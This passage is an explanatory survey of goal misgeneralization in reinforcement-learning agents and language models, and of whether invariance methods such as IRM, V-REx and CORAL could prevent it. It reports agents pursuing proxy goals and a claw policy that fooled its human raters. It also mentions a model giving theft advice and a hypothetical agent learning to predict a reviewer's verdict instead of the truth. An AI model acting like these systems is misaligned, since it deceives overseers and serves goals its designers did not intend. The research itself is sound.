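# Whether domain generalization and invariance methods mitigate goal misgeneralization

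## What goal misgeneralization is and why training data can leave the goal open

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The usual example is a video game in which an agent earns points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin sits at the right-hand end. When researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles about as well as before. The designers awarded the points correctly, but "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same points all through training, and the agent learned to go right.

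Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and in deployment. Researchers who study it have spent more than a decade developing remedies for a similar fault in classifiers. Whether any of those remedies can keep an agent pursuing its intended goal depends on what information the remedy needs and whether training supplies it.

### Policies, rewards and environments

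A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. The intended goal is the one the designer rewards. A proxy goal is another goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but diverges from the intended goal outside it. A level is one generated instance of a game or maze.

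Most work on distribution shift concerns supervised learning, where a model predicts a label y from an input x, such as a diagnosis from a scan. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n labelled examples and a loss function ℓ that measures the error on each, ERM selects the predictor f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

When examples come from several sources, ERM pools them and ignores which source each came from. An environment, or domain, is one such source with its own statistics, such as one hospital or one way of generating game levels. In domain generalization, the learner has labelled data from several environments and must do well in an unseen one, with no data from it. Domain adaptation has the same aim, but the learner also has unlabelled data from the deployment environment during training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani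 and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares these and other settings by the data they allow, and the table below follows that comparison.

| Setting | Labelled training data | Data from the deployment environment during training | Where the model must do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | One environment | Labelled, since training and deployment share an environment | The same environment |
| Multitask learning | Several environments | Labelled, for the same reason | The same several environments |
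| Domain adaptation | Several environments | Unlabelled only | A new environment |
| Domain generalization | Several environments | None | A new environment |

ERM is a method that researchers can also apply in the domain generalization setting, where it serves as the baseline for more elaborate algorithms. Without data from the deployment environment, any algorithm must assume that some statistical regularity holds in both training and deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that algorithms differ in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it. Invariance methods favour features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment.

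This vocabulary also applies to agents with little change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats both classifiers and agents as functions from inputs to outputs. An agent's inputs are its observations so far, and its outputs are its actions.

### The standard test cases

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first deliberate demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning in their 2022 paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with randomly generated levels. Their agents saw only the screen's pixels and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. With so many layouts, an agent cannot memorize a sequence of moves and has to learn to play well, but this variety did not ensure that the agents learned the right goal.

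In CoinRun, the game with the coin, the agent starts at the left of the level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In testing it lay at a random accessible spot, and the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. (Putting the coin at random places in a small share of the training levels greatly reduces the failure.)

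The researchers described the agent's proxy as "go right" and tested that description against a rival, "go to the wall". When they made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". The same training process produced a different proxy in the network's critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates.

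In the first of two maze tests, the agent earned a reward during training for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When the cheese was placed at random during testing, the agent still went to the corner.

In the second maze test, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location, so it could not succeed by learning a fixed position. Langosco and colleagues then gave it mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that it had to match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which the only way to the gem led through the red line), so the network and its training method strongly favoured colour. This was misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, but not if the designer wanted it to reach yellow things, and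 the training rewards fit both goals equally well.

Keys and Chests is a maze in which the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys pictured in its inventory at the top of the screen. Even in training, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for opening chests, but it worked well enough while keys were scarce. The agent also achieved it more often during an episode, which Langosco and colleagues offer as one reason the agent learned it.

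Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression. Each expression had two unknowns, which the model had to ask the user about. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model still asked "What's 6?" before it answered. Asking a question first had been part of doing the task correctly in all ten examples.

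### How it differs from incompetence and from a bad reward

An agent can also fail in a new setting by losing its skills. Shah and colleagues show both failures in an agent that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near one spot and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, which is goal misgeneralization. The agent scored lower than a random policy would have, which is around 0 or 1.

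Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation. They compare two explanations of the path a policy takes in the new setting. The path could come from an agent that is maximizing some reward function, or from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. They calculate the path's probability under each explanation, averaged over a prior on the possible reward functions or rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy's reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. The method worked as intended in a small grid world. Paths that headed for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.0674 for the paths of a policy that wandered after its starting point changed. However, the researchers generated these paths with simple rules rather than trained networks, and they concede that the computation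 quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or "desire" anything. They also require that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the right behaviour.

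*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the consequences of actions and one that predicts their reward. Better predictions of consequences would normally make such an agent more reliable in new settings. But if the reward component is systematically biased, they also make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong outcomes. A method that improves generalization in the usual sense may therefore fail to reduce goal misgeneralization, or may make it worse.

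A wrongly specified reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralization. Ngo and colleagues cite a policy that was trained from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the human supervisors mistakenly rewarded it. In CoinRun, the feedback was correct. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the same reward function that trained it, so writing a better reward function would not help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system can have both faults at once.

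Outside toy games, it can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from goal misgeneralization or from feedback that rewarded the wrong behavior. InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suggest that training had mostly covered innocuous questions, where "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But the raters during training were told to put helpfulness first and might well have rewarded the advice, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

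### Levels that tell two goals apart

Whether training can separate two goals depends on the levels it contains. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines V(π, θ) as the expected total intended reward that policy π earns in level θ, with later rewards counting for less, and W(π, θ) as the same total under the proxy goal.

A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes W in θ also maximizes V in θ. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the best route to the corner is also the best route to the cheese. So is a maze where the cheese lies on the only path to the corner.

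A level is C-distinguishing, for some constant C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that maximizes the proxy reward W falls short of the best possible intended reward V by more than C. A maze with the cheese down a side passage qualifies. The constant excludes levels where the two goals differ but pursuing the proxy loses almost no intended reward. The definition deliberately considers only lost intended reward, not lost proxy reward, because only a loss of intended reward can lead training to move the policy away from the proxy. The share of training levels that are C-distinguishing is α.

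### Why rewards cannot break the tie

Suppose that α is zero, so that every training level is non-distinguishing. The ambiguity argument then runs as follows.

1. Training changes a policy only in response to the rewards that it earns on training levels.
2. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly earns the maximum intended reward on every one of those levels. So does a policy that pursues the intended goal perfectly.
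3. The two policies have equal scores, so the rewards cannot favour either. Adding more levels of the same kind leaves the tie in place, however many there are.
4. Training still ends with one policy or another. Which one depends on inductive bias (the tendency of a model and training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well) and on chance, such as the random starting weights of the network.
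5. To settle the matter deliberately, the designer has to bring in something more. It might be a distinguishing level, a human answer about which goal is meant, or a change to the inductive bias itself.

The rewards do not rule out the agent learning the proxy, but this does not mean that it will. Shah and colleagues note that both outcomes are possible, though inductive bias will typically make one of them much more likely. That bias could favour the intended goal, but Langosco and colleagues give reasons to expect it to favour the proxy in many cases. A proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal, or may give the learner more frequent signs of success.

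Real training data usually contain some evidence about which goal is intended, but an agent can still learn the wrong one. This happened in Keys and Chests and in another case that Shah and colleagues describe. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters but gave no reward themselves. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but preferring shields had reduced its reward so little during training that training did not correct the preference.

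Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the argument that covers rare distinguishing levels. If rewards are scaled so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of distinguishing levels in training. Practical training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α ≤ ε, this policy is an acceptable result of training. With α at 1%, ignoring the cheese loses at most a hundredth of the attainable reward. If the share of distinguishing levels then rises to β in deployment, the same policy can lose more than βC. Like the exact argument, this is a theorem about what can happen, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model inductive bias.

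*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general formal statement, though its main subject is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. It represents the world as a causal influence diagram, a graph of random variables that includes the agent's decisions and a utility, which is the quantity that training rewards. A distribution shift is an intervention that changes how some of the variables behave. Training covers a limited set S of distributions.

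Training has what they term goal-environment ambiguity between the true objective U and an alternative U′ if U and U′ have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution in S. The alternative diverges substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for U′ does very badly by U. Their lemma states that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′, and the training procedure may output any agent that is optimal for U on S, then it may output one that misgeneralizes. The proof considers an agent that is optimal for U′ under all distributions. By ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U on S, so training may output it. It does very badly by U under some distribution outside S because U′ diverges substantially.

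Their example of the ambiguity is an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to catch.

Friedl and colleagues idealize the agent as exactly optimal on every training distribution, and they set no threshold for doing "very badly". Those are mild simplifications. Their more important assumption is that the training procedure is indifferent between optimal agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. The lemma would not apply if the procedure's inductive bias reliably selected the intended goal, or if the set S were broad enough to include a distribution on which U and U′ disagree. A method can therefore prevent goal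 misgeneralization only if it widens the training distributions or changes which of the equally good solutions training prefers.

This problem is familiar to distribution-shift researchers. An agent that runs right instead of to the coin has relied on a spurious feature, one that predicts success in training but not in general, as an image classifier does when it recognizes objects by their backgrounds. In their discussion of related work, Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments, as invariant risk minimization and related methods try to do, "might help" a model learn the true cause of its reward. They did not test this, and their standard CoinRun training set could not have been used to test it. The coin is at the right end of every level in that set, so going right is as invariant as getting the coin, however the levels are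 divided into environments. An invariance method would need something more like their other CoinRun training sets, in which some of the coins were placed at random.

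## Invariant risk minimization and what it needs in order to work

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Langosco and colleagues suggested might help, trains one model on several environments and penalizes it for using features whose relation to the label changes between them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a classifier can do well in training by using only the ground, and it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows are on grass in one and 90% in the other. This difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow, but ERM discards that information when it pools the data.

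### Causes, effects and stable correlations

The method borrows an idea from the study of causation. The relation between an outcome and its causes tends to survive changes elsewhere in the system, while the relation between an outcome and its effects often does not. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

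Here X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Training data come from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. A least-squares predictor of Y then has these coefficients:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.09 on X₁, 0.91 on X₂ | 0.05 on X₁, 0.95 on X₂ |

Within either environment, the most accurate predictor uses both inputs and puts nearly all its weight on X₂. An intervention that set X₂ to a million would make its predictions absurd. The predictor that uses X₁ alone is less accurate in training, but its coefficient is the same in both environments and the intervention does not affect it. (A predictor that ignores both inputs is also perfectly stable, and useless, so stability cannot be the only requirement.)

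Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y. An intervention is valid if it leaves the average of Y given its causes unchanged and keeps the noise in Y within a finite range. This result is useful because a program can measure invariance, but nobody can determine a causal graph from the pixels of an image. The idea also looks promising for goal misgeneralization, because in CoinRun touching the coin causes the reward, while reaching the end wall only coincides with it.

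### The objective and two practical penalties

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The objective is:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower Rₑ(w′ ∘ Φ)

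The sum on the first line rewards accuracy. The constraint on the second line requires one classifier to be the best for every environment, given the features. If Φ includes the grass, the best classifier for one country will give grass more weight than the best classifier for the other, so no single w is best for both.

This is a two-level problem, because checking any candidate Φ means solving a separate minimization in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, IRMv1:

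minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Φ is now the whole predictor and outputs a score, while w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if all the scores were scaled up or down slightly, and it is zero when no such rescaling would reduce that loss. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to accuracy, and IRMv1 is the same as ERM when λ = 0.

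Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses across the m training environments:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ Rₑ(Φ) + γ · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

The weight γ plays the same role as λ. A model that relies on an unstable feature will usually do better in some environments than in others, and V-REx penalizes the difference. It may raise the loss in the easiest environment to bring the losses closer together. This is a weakness when one environment is noisier than another, because equal losses then require needlessly bad predictions in the cleaner one. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance in the penalty with its square root and offers a theory-based way to set the penalty's weight.

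### Colored MNIST in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they built from a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits.

1. They gave digits 0–4 one label and digits 5–9 the other.
2. They flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so a model that reads every digit perfectly agrees with the label only 75% of the time.
3. They coloured each image red or green to match the flipped label. The match holds 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

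In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time, so ERM relies on colour.

A small calculation shows how IRMv1 can reverse this choice. Code the label, the shape and the colour each as +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The best score from shape alone is 0.5 times the shape in both environments (75% right minus 25% wrong). The best score from colour alone is 0.6 times the colour in one environment and 0.8 times the colour in the other. A compromise of 0.7 is too large for the first environment and too small for the second, so the derivatives that IRMv1 penalizes are +0.07 and −0.07. The colour predictor has a total loss of 0.51, against 0.75 for shape, but IRMv1 adds a penalty of 0.0098 λ to colour and none to shape. Once λ passes about 25, shape has the lower total.

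The table gives the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues measured with neural networks, along with the V-REx result from Krueger and colleagues.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images, which cannot see colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

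IRM gives up about 17 points of training accuracy and gains about 50 in the test environment. However, these scores benefited from settings chosen partly by accuracy on the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings this way and that Krueger and colleagues reused them. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random for 100 runs, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss than ERM. But choosing among those runs by their training objective, the only option for a designer who cannot test in deployment conditions, would have picked a network that did notably worse in the test environment than always outputting zero.

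### The same reasoning in CoinRun

The following application to CoinRun is deduced from the method's definition, not taken from a published experiment. It uses the simpler task of predicting, from a moment in the game, whether the agent has earned its reward. Two available features are whether the agent has touched the coin and whether it has reached the end wall.

In the standard training levels, the two features always coincide. A predictor based on either one has zero loss and zero penalty, so the objective is the same for both at every value of λ.

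Suppose instead that the designer uses two level generators, and the coin is beside the wall in 98% of levels from one and 90% from the other. The wall's reliability now varies, so IRM penalizes a predictor that uses it. But the wall is also wrong in 6% of the pooled levels, and the coin never is. ERM should therefore also learn to use the coin, if training runs to the optimum and the network can recognize the coin. Colored MNIST was hard for ERM because the intended feature was the weaker predictor, but in CoinRun it is the stronger one.

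Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge the general point in the dialogue that closes their paper, where one of two fictional students argues that ERM is especially suitable when some available predictor has zero error, although it may need data from many environments. Krueger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the full input and the label does not. Any predictor that uses the full input correctly is then already invariant, so they do not expect IRM to improve on ERM. They argue that V-REx still can, because it puts more weight on reducing the loss where it is highest. CoinRun is a case of covariate shift, since a given situation earns the same reward wherever it occurs.

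Noisy rewards could make IRM useful, but only if the noise favours the proxy. If a fault flips 25% of the rewards at random, the coin agrees with the recorded reward 75% of the time and the wall about 72%, so the coin is still the better predictor. Colour predicted the labels better than shape did in Colored MNIST because it tracked the labels after the flips, including the wrong ones. The equivalent in CoinRun would be human raters who sometimes reward an agent for finishing the level without the coin. That is partly a fault in the reward itself. IRM would also need the coin to be equally reliable under every rater, and it would not be if raters made this mistake at different rates.

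IRM could also help when exceptions are so rare that they have little effect on training. Suppose the coin is beside the wall in every level from one generator and in 99% of levels from the other, so that α, the share of distinguishing levels, is about 0.5%. Using the same squared loss as before, the best wall predictor has a total loss of about 0.02, and a training run that stops early might not reduce it further. The predictor's penalty is only about 0.0002 before weighting, but with λ = 1,000 the weighted penalty is 0.2, ten times the loss. As exceptions become rarer, the loss shrinks in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so λ has to keep growing. The exceptions must also be unevenly spread, because the wall predictor incurs no penalty if the coin is away from the wall equally often under both generators. A designer who knows which generator produces the exceptions could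 instead train on more of its levels.

### How many environments are enough

Real inputs contain many unstable features, and an invariance method has to rule out combinations of them as well as each one alone. Suppose that Colored MNIST images also had a tinted background. In one environment, colour matches the label 80% of the time and the background matches it 90% of the time. In the other, these rates are swapped. Neither cue is stable, but their sum predicts the label 85% of the time in both environments, which is more accurate than shape. An invariance method would therefore be likely to keep it, and the resulting model would fail in a deployment environment that reversed both cues.

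Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this is a general problem. In their model, each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and dₑ environmental features, whose average values depend on the environment. All are Gaussian, and the learner sees a mixture of them. They assume unlimited data from each of E environments. When the mixture is linear, the result turns on whether E exceeds dₑ:

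- If E > dₑ, then, apart from degenerate cases, the optimal solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features and works in every environment.
- If E ≤ dₑ and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the IRM constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training loss than the right answer. IRM therefore selects a predictor that will not generalize everywhere.

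Colored MNIST meets this condition because it has two training environments and only one unstable feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related theorem for linear models, which also requires more environments as the problem gets larger, but they observed that two were often enough in practice.

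Kamath and colleagues explain why two environments can be enough. They consider environments that differ in one or more parameters, such as the reliability of colour. If the inputs and labels have finitely many possible values and every probability is an analytic function of the parameters (one whose values over a small region determine it everywhere), then almost any two parameter settings are enough to identify all the invariances that exact IRM needs. The balanced colours and backgrounds above are one of the rare exceptions. If the probabilities are continuous but not analytic, even infinitely many training environments can be too few, because the relation may change direction outside the range that training covers. The guarantee applies to the exact constraint with unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier w. For the linear version that IRMv1 approximates, their proof assumes infinitely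 many environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear features is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs that resemble the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution on all other inputs. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as dₑ grows, and it matches the ideal predictor on all but a tiny share of the training data. In a test environment whose averages are far enough from those of every training environment, it relies on environmental features for nearly every input. If the training environments are also similar to one another and the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time. The theorem extends to V-REx and several other alternatives.

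Like the ambiguity argument for agents, this theorem concerns what the objective permits. It removes the guarantee but does not establish that training would find such a predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments came close to covering all possible ones, ERM should work about as well as IRM.

### When IRMv1 departs from IRM

Having the right environments does not help if the practical penalty accepts the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues found a simple case where it does, with shape matching the label 90% of the time and colour matching it 80% and 75% of the time. These are the approximate losses for each method's best solution, with IRMv1 taken to the limit of a very large λ:

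| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour matches 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour matches 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour matches 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. All three predictors still predict according to shape whenever the two features disagree, so they are equally accurate, but IRMv1 is much less confident in those cases. This happens because the derivative only tests whether rescaling every score would help, and some predictors that use colour pass that test without being invariant in the original sense. Adding environments does not fix the problem if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

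Kamath and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally in this setting with neural networks on actual images, so the failure was milder than the theory predicts. The failure was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

This counterexample matters for agents because its intended feature is the stronger one, as in CoinRun. If the coin predicts the reward perfectly, the failure cannot arise, because the coin predictor has zero loss and zero penalty. If the rewards are imperfect, the failure can arise, and IRMv1 might then do more harm than ERM.

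Even exact IRM can choose badly among features that are all truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues describe two predictors built on such features, one with the same loss in every environment and one whose loss varies. IRM selects the second if it has lower loss in the training environments, even though its worst-case loss in other environments is higher.

Limited data also cause problems because correlations differ slightly between samples, so a strict constraint can rule out every useful predictor. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the reliabilities in a solvable example by half a percentage point or less, the strict linear version of IRM output zero for every input. A moderate λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose its value.

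### Large networks and the vanishing penalty

A network large enough to fit all its training data can avoid the penalty entirely. With half the squared error as the loss, one example with score f(x) and label y contributes (f(x) − y) · f(x) to the IRMv1 derivative. If the network reproduces every training label, f(x) − y is zero for every example, so the derivative is zero in every environment. V-REx has the same problem, because its penalty is the variance of the losses across environments, and they are all zero. A classifier that relies on colour and memorizes the exceptions then appears as invariant as one that recognizes the digits. The equivalent for an agent is a policy that earns full reward on all its training levels, which is usual in goal misgeneralization.

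Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, cite several findings that many versions of IRM stop generalizing well on large, deep models. Among the proposed fixes, a Bayesian version and one that forces the network to use few of its connections both improve results with larger models. Zhang and colleagues examined batch size, the number of examples used per training step. Most earlier work on Colored MNIST had used all 50,000 examples at once, and smaller batches raised the average accuracy of seven versions of IRM from 67.0% to 68.4%. With a batch size of 1,000, the differences between three of the versions almost disappeared. They also propose a new version that beat the others in nearly all their tests on seven datasets.

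V-REx addresses a different weakness. Krueger and colleagues altered Colored MNIST so that the mix of digits, classes or shades also differed between environments, then tried 340 random settings for each method. At the strong imbalances they highlight, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 2% to 24% of trials. V-REx was therefore more robust here, but most of its settings also failed.

### Who decides what counts as an environment

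Invariance methods also need each example to be labelled with its environment, and the pooled examples in Colored MNIST do not contain this information. In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. The data can be divided so that colour matches 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other. They can also be divided so that colour matches 85% of the time in both halves, while shape matches 70% in one and 80% in the other. Under this second division, shape is the unstable feature and IRM would keep colour. Nothing in the pooled data favours either division, so whoever assigns the environment labels is in effect choosing which feature IRM treats as unstable.

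Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting a dataset at random produces no useful differences, and that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. To use IRM against a proxy goal, a designer doesn't have to name the proxy, but must therefore divide the levels so that the proxy's reliability varies and the intended goal's does not.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on text classifiers. The researchers planted misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film plots, varied the cues' reliability across two training environments, and reversed them in the test data. The cues came from three causal mechanisms: words that depended on the label, a hidden common cause, and biased selection of examples. IRM beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1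 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set. Even a small difference between the training environments helped, but with no difference IRM had no information for identifying the unreliable cues.

Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the correlation in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%.

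These are some of the best results for IRM, and the conditions suited it. The researchers built the environments around a cue they already knew. They flipped a quarter of the labels in the biographies and a fifth in the tests with label-dependent words, which weakened the genuine signal much as the flips in Colored MNIST did. They also froze the language model's weights and trained only a linear layer on top, which has 768 weights for a two-way choice. A layer that small cannot memorize tens of thousands of noisy labels, so the penalty could not fall to zero.

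The benefit was smaller when the cue was an actor's name, which the language model had already learned something about. Grunenwald and colleagues added Morgan Freeman's name mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones. With λ = 10, overall test accuracy rose slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. The researchers leave fully trained language models and naturally occurring environments to future work.

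## How domain-generalization methods compare with ordinary training on benchmarks

IRM's advantage over ERM mostly disappears on image datasets that were not designed around a known misleading cue. The main comparison is DomainBed, a suite of datasets and code that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presented in 2021. Scores from earlier papers were hard to compare because the papers used different datasets, networks and tuning methods.

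### The DomainBed experiments

DomainBed has seven datasets and 14 algorithms, including ERM, IRM and V-REx. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of handwritten digits, and the environments in Rotated MNIST are different angles of rotation. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are mostly visual styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations.

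Every algorithm went through the same procedure:

1. Hide one environment of a dataset for testing and train on the others.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings that the designer fixes before training, such as IRM's penalty weight λ) and train with each combination.
3. Choose one of the 20 combinations by a fixed selection rule. The study compares three such rules.
4. Measure the chosen model's accuracy in the hidden environment.
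5. Repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

This came to 58,000 trained models. Training started from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on many labelled photographs, for all but the digit datasets. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and four of the other methods.

| Algorithm | Selected on training environments | Selected by leaving out one training environment at a time | Selected on the test environment |
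|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |

CORAL had the highest average accuracy of all 14 algorithms under each model-selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point and that no improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level. In their own results, however, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points under the leave-one-out rule.

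ERM also slightly outperformed the best previously published results. Its accuracy averaged 81.9% across four of the datasets, while the best earlier result on each averaged 81.6%. Much of this came from using a larger network. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any change of algorithm did.

Most of the gap between ERM and both IRM and Group DRO came from DomainNet, where ERM scored 40.9%, IRM 33.9% and Group DRO 33.3%. On the other six datasets, IRM's average was within half a point of ERM's. Many of the algorithms behave like ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero, so a random search can find settings that match ERM even if the penalty contributes nothing.

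Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that one can prove that an algorithm does not beat ERM only in a particular setting, not in general. They also doubt that some of the datasets are good tests. It is unclear why a network that has seen only photographs should recognize cartoons, and anyone who wanted a cartoon classifier would label some cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as more realistic tasks. Training data cannot confirm the invariance that an algorithm assumes, so the algorithm's performance will depend on the problem.

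### What CORAL and Group DRO assume

CORAL tries to make the network's features look statistically alike in every environment. It calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix C of the features in each environment, then penalizes differences between each pair of environments a and b:

minimize over f: Σₑ Rₑ(f) + γ · Σ ( ‖μₐ − μ_b‖² + ‖Cₐ − C_b‖² )

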